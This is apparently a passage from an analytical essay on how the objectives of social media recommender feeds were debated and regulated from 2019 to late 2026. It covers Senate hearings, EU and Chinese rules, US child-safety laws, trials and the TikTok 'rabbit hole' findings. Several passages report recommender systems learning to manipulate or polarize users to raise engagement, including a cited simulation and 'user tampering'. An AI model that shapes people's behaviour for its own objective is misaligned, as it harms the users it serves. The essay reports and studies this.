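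Part of the reason is that a lawsuit starts from an injured person, while an objective affects a whole population. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes see a video like this one in a year when a platform ranks by predicted clicks, and 15,000 do when it ranks by watch time. Changing the objective from clicks to watch time has exposed 5,000 more people. But if Ruth is one of the 15,000, and nothing else distinguishes her from the rest, there is only a one-in-three chance that she wouldn't have seen such a video under the old ranking. A civil court normally requires her to show that the change more likely than not caused her injury. Neither she nor any of the others can show this, even though the platform knows that the change affected thousands of them. Katzmann likewise suspected that the plaintiffs in *Force* might have been unable to connect Facebook's suggestions to the attacks.

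Drug law avoids this problem by requiring evidence from groups of patients before a company may sell a drug, so nobody has to prove afterwards which patient it harmed. Platforms were already comparing groups of users in A/B tests, but they chose which outcomes to measure, and none of these laws specifically required them to measure harm to users.

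## Hearings, bills and AI principles of 2019

On 25 June 2019, five weeks before the ruling in *Force*, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on what platforms' algorithms were designed to maximize. Senators from both parties described feeds as systems with an objective, and several witnesses suggested ways to change that objective. None of that year's four main bills would have regulated it directly. Governments also agreed on principles for AI in 2019. Their definitions were broad enough to cover a feed, but they wrote the principles mostly with other systems in mind.

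### "Optimizing for Engagement"

The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), takes its title from the hearing. John Thune, the Republican chairman, warned that platforms might optimize engagement for their own benefit rather than the consumer's. Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat, said companies design algorithms "to optimize for engagement as their highest priority." He asked listeners to imagine drug companies that sold medicines no outsider could test and bore no responsibility for the long-term effects.

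Tristan Harris, the former Google design ethicist, told the senators that YouTube keeps a "voodoo doll" of each user, made from past clicks and likes, and tries out videos on it to see which will hold the user longest. This fairly describes a ranker that predicts watch time for every candidate video. Harris also compared using YouTube to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, because its machines were "playing too many moves ahead," but neither YouTube's REINFORCE model nor its ranker searched ahead in this way.

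Harris's written testimony also contained a version of Russell's argument, a few months before *Human Compatible* came out. He wrote that there are two ways to control people's behaviour: predict it better, or "simplify humans by making them more predictable and reactive." He said technology was doing both, but offered no evidence that any system had learned to do the second. He was also careless with some figures. He wrote that "high depressive symptoms" had risen 170% among girls aged 13 to 18, but in his spoken testimony he gave the same percentage for the mental health of girls aged 10 to 14 and blamed social media.

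Google sent Maggie Stanphill, who ran its digital well-being programme. Thune asked her whether Google used persuasive technology, which he defined as technology designed to change people's attitudes and behaviours. She said no, and when Schatz pressed her, she said the same of YouTube. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, suggested that the answer depended on the definition, since a system that optimizes for certain goals could count as persuasive.

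Stanphill described tools that helped people limit their own use but did not change how content was ranked. YouTube had shown a billion reminders to take a break, and an Android setting that turns the screen grey at bedtime had cut night-time use by 27% among those who used it. People who turn on such a setting already want to stop, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would affect everyone else.

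Thune later asked in writing whether Google designed its algorithms to optimize engagement. Google replied that keeping people on the results page was not the objective of its search engine. It did not answer yes or no about YouTube, but wrote that it worked hard to recommend only videos that would create a "satisfying and positive user experience." Chen and colleagues had already answered the question more clearly by reporting that the main measure in their live tests was the time people spent watching. Nobody at the hearing mentioned their paper or reinforcement learning, although the New York Times article about "Reinforce" had appeared less than three weeks earlier.

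The fourth witness, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a software company, sounded the most like an alignment researcher. He said that people can automate how things get done but have to supply "the goals of what we want to do" themselves. He also argued that asking platforms to explain their algorithms would achieve little, because a trained neural network contains almost nothing that a person could follow.

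Senator Jacky Rosen, a former software developer, objected that whoever writes an algorithm has a goal in mind, whether or not the program meets it. Wolfram answered that machine learning had changed how people write software. Both had a point, but about different parts of a feed. The network that predicts whether someone will comment on a post is hard to explain, but Facebook's staff had chosen the 30 points that the company then gave a substantial comment, and a senator could have asked for that number.

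### The remedies on offer

Wolfram proposed two ways to let users choose whom to trust. In the first, the platform would still store posts and compute their features, but an outside company chosen by the user would do the final ranking. In the second, the platform would still do the ranking, but within constraints set by a company the user chose. Engineers could build these constraints into the loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

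Suppose a feed has ten places, and ranking by predicted engagement fills seven with left-leaning posts and three with right-leaning ones. A constraint requiring equal numbers would replace the two left-leaning posts with the lowest predicted engagement with the next two from the right. The feed would still show the posts of each kind that ranked highest for engagement. The first proposal allows a bigger change, since an outside ranker could ignore engagement. However, Wolfram expected the platform to sell the advertising and pay the ranker a commission. If the commission depended on advertising revenue, the ranker would have the same reason as the platform to keep people watching.

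Google replied that people who wanted a different ranking could already use another service. Wolfram had anticipated this reply, arguing that people can't choose among many competing versions of Facebook because they need to be where their friends are.

Harris wanted the law to treat platforms like doctors and lawyers, who know their clients' weaknesses and have a duty not to exploit them. In his written answers, he suggested separating platforms' profits from the time users spent on them, much as regulators had separated energy companies' profits from the amount of energy they sold. He also asked what would happen if companies stopped basing staff bonuses on engagement. Changing bonuses would have affected what companies chose to build and launch, which no change to a single ranking model could do.

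Richardson called many consumer products "optimization systems" that benefit the company regardless of the harm to everyone else. Her example was Waze, Google's navigation app, which had sent motorway traffic through residential streets that weren't built for it. Residents were harmed even if they didn't use the app, much as a false rumour on a feed can harm a candidate who doesn't use the feed. She recommended that companies assess the effects of their algorithms before release and publish the results. She also made the proposal at the hearing that most resembled drug approval, which was for Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995, to review risky products before and after they reached the market.

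### Four bills

Members of Congress introduced four relevant bills in 2019, and none became law.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would have regulated | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETOUR Act | April | Interface design and experiments on users | Stalled in committee; reintroduced in 2021 and 2023 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | April | Automated decision systems | Stalled in committee; reintroduced from 2022 |
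| SMART Act | July | Autoplay, infinite scroll and similar features | Stalled in committee |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act | October | Ranking based on inferred data | Stalled in committee; reintroduced in 2021, then added to a child-safety bill |

Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act dealt most directly with feeds. It targeted the "opaque algorithm". *Proposed Bill Seeks to Limit the Audacity of Opacity on the Internet* (Glover and Nicolas, 2021) quotes the later House version's definition of the term as a "ranking system that determines the order or manner that information is furnished". The definition covered only rankings that used data about the individual user. A platform would have had to tell users about such a ranking and, according to JD Supra's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Increase Internet Transparency and Consumer Control Over Content*, offer them an unfiltered version. That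 version could still rank by information users had supplied for that purpose, such as search terms.

LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021) gives the bill's purpose as letting people use a platform "without being manipulated by algorithms driven by user-specific data". The bill's duties concerned that data, but not what the ranking maximized. If a platform ranked videos by their average watch time across all viewers, everyone would see a video averaging nine minutes above one averaging four. This ranking would probably have qualified as unfiltered, though its objective was still watch time.

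At the hearing, Thune had asked whether users should be able to flip a switch between the two versions. Wolfram doubted it would work, because a platform would have a strong incentive to make the unfiltered version bad. Harris thought most people would leave the switch alone, since the ranked feed saved them time. Thune introduced the bill four months later with two Democrats and two other Republicans. LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2019) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee that day. A 2023 version, summarized in AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Sec. 13 ("Filter Bubble Transparency")* (2023), also lapsed. It would have forbidden platforms to discriminate against people who chose the alternative, which partly met Wolfram's objection.

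The DETOUR Act, a bill by Mark Warner and Deb Fischer, would have banned services with more than 100 million users from using interfaces designed to impair people's choices in order to get their consent or data. Fischer raised the bill at the hearing, and Harris gave her an example of such an interface. When people tried to delete their Facebook accounts, the site showed them the faces of friends who would supposedly miss them. Harris said Facebook chose those faces to make people stay.

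The bill would also have restricted experiments on users. A company would have needed users' informed consent before dividing them into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. It would also have had to disclose, at least every 90 days, any experiments intended to promote engagement. Read literally, these rules covered many of the A/B tests that platforms used to choose between rankings. None of the other three bills addressed this testing. The rules would have made the tests more visible and harder to run. If only volunteers could take part, the results might not have held for other users, even in tests meant to reduce harm.

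Josh Hawley's SMART Act, short for Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology, would have banned infinite scroll, most autoplay and rewards for frequent use. It would also have limited users by default to 30 minutes a day on each social media platform, though they could change the limit. This limit resembles the capped reward in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and it too would have left the ranking within the allowed time unchanged.

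Ron Wyden and Cory Booker proposed the Algorithmic Accountability Act. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Panel Eyes Algorithms, Social Media and ‘Persuasive Technology’*, it would have made technology companies find and remove discriminatory bias in their algorithms and given the Federal Trade Commission new powers. It defined an automated decision system as a computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision that affects consumers. A feed fits that definition, but companies would have had to assess only "high-risk" systems, and the assessments would have covered accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. A feed that kept people up late at night could have passed on all six. Companies could also have kept their assessments private.

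### Europe on manipulation and online harm

Four months before the hearing, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had adopted the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019). Its wording was closer to the language of alignment than that of any of the American bills. The declaration says that data-driven systems keep seeking the best solution within parameters set by their developers. The ministers warned that, at scale, such optimization favours some values over others and shapes the surroundings in which people make decisions, including people who don't use the system.

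The ministers were also concerned that machine learning could influence people's emotions and thoughts, sometimes without their noticing. Their main example was micro-targeting, in which an advertiser or campaign sends tailored messages to small groups. The declaration's wording covers both this deliberate manipulation and the kind in Russell's argument, which nobody has to intend. But the declaration was not binding. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts declaration on manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* reports that the ministers asked states to consider further protections against the targeted use of data. They also called for public debate about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

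The British government published its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019. It proposed that companies hosting users' content should owe them a duty of care, enforced by a regulator. The government organized the paper by type of harm, such as terrorist material, child abuse, self-harm and disinformation, and treated ranking as one of the ways harmful content spreads. The regulator would be able to demand information about how algorithms select content, and companies would have to be open about design practices that encourage prolonged use. The duty of care could have covered a feed's objective if it foreseeably caused one of the listed harms, but the paper did not treat the objective as a separate subject. The white paper led to the Online Safety Act of 2023.

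### Where the AI principles put recommendation

In the same month, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It defined AI systems as systems that are given a complex goal, perceive their surroundings through data, and decide on the best action to achieve the goal. Leike and colleagues' agent and YouTube's REINFORCE policy would both meet this definition. A companion paper on the definition explained reinforcement learning and cited recommender systems that suggest what people might like to buy as an example of its use.

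The guidelines cover manipulation under the first of their seven requirements, human agency and oversight. The experts warned that AI can influence behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, including "unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning". That could describe what Harris feared from YouTube. However, they mentioned recommendations as an example of low stakes. In a footnote on how much explanation AI systems should provide, they wrote that inaccurate shopping recommendations raise little ethical concern compared with a system that helps decide whether a prisoner gets parole. They were thinking of inaccurate recommendations, not ones that accurately predict what someone will click but are bad for them.

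The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They define an AI system as one that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. A feed's recommender system meets every part of this definition, including the objectives. Under the transparency principle, which also mentions recommendations, people adversely affected by a system should be able to learn the logic behind its output and challenge it. This remedy suits someone refused a loan better than someone who regrets spending an evening watching recommended videos. The 2019 text includes respect for autonomy under human-centred values but has no principle on manipulation.

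In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI that moved from ethics to possible law. The risks to fundamental rights it listed included online intermediaries' use of AI to prioritize information for their users, which can affect free expression and political freedom. But the strictest duties were to apply only to "high-risk" systems, which would generally have to be both in a risky sector and used in a way likely to create significant risks. The examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of government. Social media was not among them, so a feed could have fallen outside the strictest duties however much harm it did. The EU's later AI Act kept the idea of high risk but dropped this two-part test.

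### Why the two lines of policy stayed apart

None of these texts explains why rules for AI and rules for feeds developed separately, so the reasons have to be inferred from what the drafters wrote and who they were.

Different committees are only part of the explanation. In the US Senate, all four bills went to the Commerce Committee. The Council of Europe's declaration on manipulation grew out of the work of an expert committee on AI and human rights, according to Digital Watch. The organisation's next text, described in Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts recommendation on human rights impacts of algorithmic systems*, covered both freedom of thought and equal treatment. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body on AI, was another exception. In February 2020 it published a review of online targeting that included recommender systems, and it wanted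 the planned online harms regulator to oversee them. The division was clearer at the European Commission, which was preparing a separate package of rules for platforms.

The drafters' examples, which are on record, are probably a better explanation. People writing about AI were thinking of a biased hiring tool, a parole decision or a medical device, where a single output can injure an identifiable person and the natural remedies are accuracy, fairness and human review. Those writing about platforms proposed removal, parental controls and limits on use, because they were thinking of a terrorist video, a child watching something disturbing, or a teenager who couldn't stop scrolling. A ranking objective that slightly shifts what millions of people see fits neither set of examples well.

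The hearing shows how little the two groups knew of each other's work. Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, asked the witnesses about the EU guidelines, published eleven weeks earlier. Wolfram said he wasn't familiar with them, and none of the others said they were. Young was interested in the passage on transparency and didn't mention the one on manipulation, the subject of the hearing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had told the subcommittee in a letter the day before that it had helped draft the OECD principles, but the senators didn't bring them up.

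Alignment researchers could have connected the two discussions, but they had little part in either. None of the four witnesses came from the field. The EU group included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011 and had since funded alignment research. The OECD based its picture of an AI system on the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. So the field's idea of a system that pursues an objective had reached the drafters, but as far as the texts show, the argument that feeds were already such systems had not. Russell's book came out in October 2019, after both sets of principles, and few of his colleagues had written anything about feeds that a drafter could have used.

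## How recommender systems entered the law after 2020

In 2019, the year of the Senate hearing, a legal scholar and a computer scientist proposed regulating recommendation itself. In *Regulating Recommending*, Cobbe and Singh (2019) observed that the debate about online harms had focused on the content platforms host and paid comparatively little attention to how platforms spread it. By the end of 2022, both China and the European Union had rules that defined recommendation software and attached duties to it.

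A legal duty can apply to a feed's objective, its inputs (the data the ranking uses), its interface (how people see and control it) or its outcome (what happens to people). A company can often comply with a duty on one of these without changing the others. Under Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act, for instance, a company could still have ranked videos by watch time.

### China's provisions of 2022

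Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules on 31 December 2021 that took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), cover anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide information online in mainland China. The definition lists several types of software, including software that personalizes recommendations, ranks items, filters search results, generates content or assigns jobs. The rules therefore apply to apps that dispatch food couriers as well as to video feeds.

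Article 8 comes closest to regulating an objective. Companies must regularly check their models, data and results, and may not set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. Read strictly, this could rule out training on watch time wherever it produced compulsive viewing. But the article doesn't define addiction, so a company could keep watch time as its objective and argue that its users weren't addicted. In alignment terms, the rule resembles a limit on side effects, because the company may pursue its goal as long as it avoids one kind of damage. Article 18 repeats the ban on inducing addiction, specifically to protect minors.

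Under Article 17, users must be able to turn off recommendations or choose ones that don't target their personal characteristics. They must also be able to delete the tags a company has attached to them. These duties govern the inputs and the interface, much like the viewer's off switch. Article 16 requires companies to publish the "purposes and motives" of their algorithms and the main ways they work. This nominally requires companies to disclose the objective, but a company could probably comply by writing that it helps people find videos they enjoy.

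A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilize people must also file its algorithm with the authorities within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and the company's own assessment of it. The company must update the filing within ten working days of a change. Filing is a modest form of oversight because it gives officials information they would need to correct a system but doesn't restrict the system's objective, inputs, interface or outcome.

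The provisions also specify which values companies must promote. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to display content that reflects those orientations on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows, with manual intervention where necessary. These duties govern what people see. They are the most literal attempt in any of these laws to align a feed with a set of values, in this case values chosen by the state. Article 14 forbids companies from manipulating the same trending lists to influence public opinion on their own behalf.

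A company that breaks the main rules first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $16,000 when the rules took effect. That is trivial for a large platform, but the authorities can also suspend updates to the service, which would hurt a video app far more.

Russia followed on 1 October 2023 with requirements for sites that select information by analysing users' preferences, according to GRATA International's *Requirements for internet sites, software and information systems with recommendation technologies*.

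### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritize information, including by "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". This definition doesn't depend on how the system works internally, so a myopic ranker and a policy trained with RL both qualify, whether or not either is an agent.

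The strictest duties fall on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and began to apply to the first of them in August 2023. The Act came into full effect on 17 February 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *Recommender systems*.

| Duty | Who bears it | What it governs | Nearest alignment concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the main parameters of the ranking and why they matter | All but small platforms | Disclosure of the objective and inputs | None |
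| Make any choice between rankings easy to find and change | All but small platforms | Interface | The viewer's off switch |
| Offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms | Inputs | The viewer's off switch |
| Assess systemic risks every year | Very large platforms | Outcome | Side effects |
| Reduce those risks | Very large platforms | Outcome, and the objective if necessary | Side effects and correction |
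| Submit to a yearly independent audit | Very large platforms | Compliance with the other duties | Oversight |

The first duty extends to ordinary users what the EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and businesses had given to sellers. A platform can meet it without revealing much. It could say that a post's position depends mostly on how likely the user is to interact with it, without disclosing whether a comment counts as much as one like or thirty. Blockx and Krook (2024) argue in *The EU legal framework for algorithmic recommender systems* that transparency is hard to achieve, especially towards consumers, and wouldn't be enough to let them control what they are shown.

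The feed without profiling gives people an alternative, but few use it. A Commission official said in November 2026 that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Some people may have tried it and preferred the personalized feed, but the low figure is also consistent with platform staff telling Partnership on AI in 2020 that only 1 or 2% of users ever adjust a control.

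The duties on risk matter more for the recommender's objective. A very large platform must assess the risks its service poses, including harm to minors, to elections and to users' physical and mental well-being, and consider how the design of its recommender system contributes. It must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The platform must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and the Act's examples include testing and adapting the recommender. If a platform fails to meet these duties, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

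This approach avoids the difficulty that defeated Ruth, the invented plaintiff in New York. If a change of objective exposes thousands more people to false cures, the platform has to consider that total, and nobody has to identify each of them. The Act also lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, but Claire, in Lyon, would still have to link the breach to her own hospital stay.

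### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves most systems alone. The Commission's proposal did not list recommender systems as high-risk.

Parliament tried to class the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk in a text that its committees approved on 11 May 2023. The reason was that these platforms have so many users that they can strongly influence public opinion and elections. According to Deloitte's summary, the classification would have brought duties on data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Most of these duties govern inputs and process. The accuracy requirement would have done little, since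 a ranker can predict very accurately which content will keep someone awake. Human oversight is closer to corrigibility, but platforms' engineers could already replace their models.

The full Parliament adopted the amendment in June 2023, but negotiators rejected it in the talks with member states that ended that December (MLex, *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*). The most likely reason is overlap with the Digital Services Act, which Deloitte had already warned about. Under the preamble to the final AI Act, very large platforms that manage their risks under that law are presumed to have met the corresponding duties for AI embedded in their services. MLex also reported that recommenders might still fall under the AI Act through its provisions on self-employment, presumably because a ranking can determine what a video maker earns.

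One of the Act's bans could still apply to a feed. Since 2 February 2025, it has been illegal to supply or use an AI system that employs subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the system impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems with that "objective" or that "effect". It comes closer than anything else in these laws to covering user tampering, which also requires no human intention. According to the preamble, the harm may accumulate over time, which makes the ban easier to apply to recommender systems, since no single recommendation matters much.

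The ban still does not cover all user tampering. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, a simulated recommender increased clicks by polarizing its simulated users. If a real system led people to click on more partisan articles, a regulator would still have to show that they had suffered significant harm and that the system had impaired their judgement. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission recognized that a system can learn manipulative techniques because feedback during training rewards them, but it also treated personalized recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can control it.

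The latest change to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise AI systems embedded in very large platforms, with some exceptions for national authorities. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus adds no duty about a feed's objective, and it postpones the rules for uses listed as high-risk until 2 December 2027. If Parliament's amendment on recommenders had survived, its duties would therefore not yet apply, whereas very large platforms have had duties under the Digital Services Act since 2023.

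### Feeds for minors and the question of speech

American states have mostly regulated feeds to protect children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed on 20 June 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. California passed a similar law that September. Both laws define a feed as addictive if it selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has asked to follow.

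The legal definition of an "addictive" feed depends on the feed's inputs rather than its effect on users. A feed that showed every teenager the same ten clips, chosen because they hold the average teenager longest, would not meet the definition. A personalized feed trained on what teenagers later say was worth their time would meet it, even if it led them to put their phones down earlier. Parental consent governs the interface and lets a parent turn the feed off.

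New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the law's duties begin 180 days after her office issues the final version. California's law was due to apply from January 2025 to users a platform knows to be minors, but NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued on free speech grounds. On 9 September 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to block the restriction on feeds, but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. The judges reasoned that whether a personalized feed expresses anything depends on how each platform's algorithm works, and that NetChoice had not shown that most feeds do.

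That reasoning draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision of 1 July 2024 about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed by its own standards, for instance by demoting hate speech. But she said the decision did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A year earlier, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Court had avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

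Lower courts have since disagreed about that question. TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania, Nylah Anderson, who tried it and died. In August 2024 the Third Circuit let her mother's lawsuit continue, reasoning that Section 230 doesn't protect a recommendation if it is the platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody*. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in a case against Facebook over the radicalization of the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

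A company's choice of objective therefore matters legally, which it didn't in 2019. A feed that follows the company's own standards is protected speech, but on the Third Circuit's view the company can be sued over what it recommends. Legislatures could more easily regulate a feed that responds only to engagement, since it may have weaker constitutional protection. Courts that follow *Force v. Facebook* would still treat such a feed as a neutral tool. Most real feeds combine predicted engagement with quality scores and demotions, so they fit partly into both categories.

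### The American trials of 2026

The plaintiffs in the first trials over social media addiction mostly avoided these questions by suing over the apps' design instead of their content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman known as K.G.M. $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

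Negligence law addresses the harm a system causes, and the verdict did not require either company to change its ranking. The $6 million in damages equals about 16 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. The financial threat comes from the thousands of other cases still waiting. Like a penalty in the regulator's version of the off-switch game, damages can make a harmful design unprofitable, but only if courts award them often enough.

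New Mexico won more in a separate case. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its services. On 6 August a judge added $567 million and ordered new protections for young people after ruling that the company had also created a public nuisance, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement with states over social media harms to children*, citing Reuters. Meta said it would appeal.

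The largest case began in Oakland on 18 August, when 29 states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive, misleading the public and illegally collecting children's data. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing how few people used them in early tests. Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. Reported totals ranged from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. Prothom Alo's *Meta, US states agree $16.7b settlement in landmark teen safety case* gives the lower figure as a maximum, payable in ten annual instalments, each less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement needed court approval to take effect.

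Its terms affect the apps more than the money does:

| Term for users under 18 | What it governs | Nearest alignment concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours a day across Meta's apps by default, not counting messages or long videos | Outcome (time spent) | A capped reward |
| No access between midnight and 6 a.m. by default | Interface | An off switch set in advance |
| An optional feed without personalization | Inputs | The viewer's off switch |
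| Hidden like counts on minors' posts | Interface | None |
| An independent auditor for ten years | Compliance | Oversight |

The Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* reports the option of a feed without personalization. None of these terms changes what the ordinary feed optimizes during the two hours, but some address competition between platforms. If TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent limits, Meta's overnight block will lengthen to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily allowance will fall to one hour per app within the same two-hour total. A company that limits teenagers on its own risks losing them to a rival, so a conditional promise makes a stricter limit less risky to accept.

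A second Los Angeles trial was to test claims by two teenagers against Meta and Snap. Meta settled with both teenagers, reaching the second settlement on 30 October, two days after jury selection was due to begin. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reported that the trial would probably go ahead against Snap alone.

### TikTok and the viewing-time signal

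The European Commission was slower to act on feeds. Under the Digital Services Act, it first issues preliminary findings, which the company can answer or try to resolve with binding commitments. The Commission can decide that the company broke the law and impose a fine only after this step.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive. It objected that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" people with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook on 10 July (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026). The features it named included infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendation, so that case concerns mostly the interface but partly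 the ranking.

In a third finding, this one about the ranking itself, the European Commission preliminarily concluded on 6 November that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more such videos the feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that repeated exposure can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. According to mitk.am, one official said this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed the engagement-based model of recommendation.

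According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission objects that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. For example, a feed might add one point to a topic for every ten seconds of viewing and subtract two when someone presses "not interested". If a teenager presses the button on a dieting video, then watches three more for 40 seconds each, the topic gains 12 points and loses 2, so the feed shows more dieting videos. Without the points for viewing time, the topic's score would be −2.

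The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. This approach is much closer to value learning than the earlier cases were, because it treats what people say they want as better evidence of their wishes than how long they keep watching. It would help a viewer like Tom, who can't stop watching once he has started, but only if he uses the controls.

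The effect of the change depends on what "signal" means. If TikTok only deleted viewing time from each user's record, that would change only the model's input, and engineers could still train the model to predict viewing time from likes and follows and rank videos by the prediction. Removing viewing time from the ranking score as well would change the objective. Explicit preferences are also much scarcer than viewing data, so the feed might become less relevant but no healthier for the many people who never express any.

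The Commission's case doesn't require evidence that TikTok's system learned to change people. A myopic ranker that keeps showing someone more of what they watched yesterday would produce the same rabbit hole. Asked about radicalization, one official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

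None of these cases against TikTok and Meta had led to a fine by early December 2026. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counted 20 preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act and fines on only three companies: €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it prefers improvements to penalties. Meta's binding commitments of 30 November are an example, but they concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. Other parts of the investigation continue, including one on how visible Facebook and Instagram make political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

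### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, five days after the TikTok finding, the Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which could be applied to the juicer seller but probably not to YouTube. For the first time, EU consumer law would directly address features designed to maximize engagement, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. Users would be able to turn off endless scrolling and autoplay. A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

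The right to turn these features off regulates the interface and gives viewers another off switch. Several members of the European Parliament objected that it puts the burden on the user. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, complained of an off switch hidden in the settings of apps built to undermine personal choice. Her group wants non-personalized recommendations to be the default. TikTok's 0.2% figure suggests that the default matters a lot, since it applies to everyone who never opens the settings. But that default would also remove recommendations that people value, and the company could still choose what the non-personalized ranking optimizes.

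In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcomed many of the proposal's ideas but questioned its scope, its coherence and how well it would protect people. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both proposals and may change them considerably.

### Alignment research and the drafters

These laws mostly have other origins. The disclosure duty in the Digital Services Act follows the 2019 rules for businesses on platforms, and its risk duties resemble those already imposed on other industries. Cobbe and Singh, working in law and computer science, had argued for regulating recommendation. The values referred to in China's provisions are those of the state.

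Alignment ideas may have had more influence on the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Commission's first draft covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns mainly about the risks of advanced AI, lobbied for a wider ban, and the final ban is wider. Other groups wanted that too, so it is unclear whose arguments persuaded lawmakers. The Commission also noted that training feedback can reward manipulation, a familiar point in alignment research, but it did so in guidelines issued after the law had passed.

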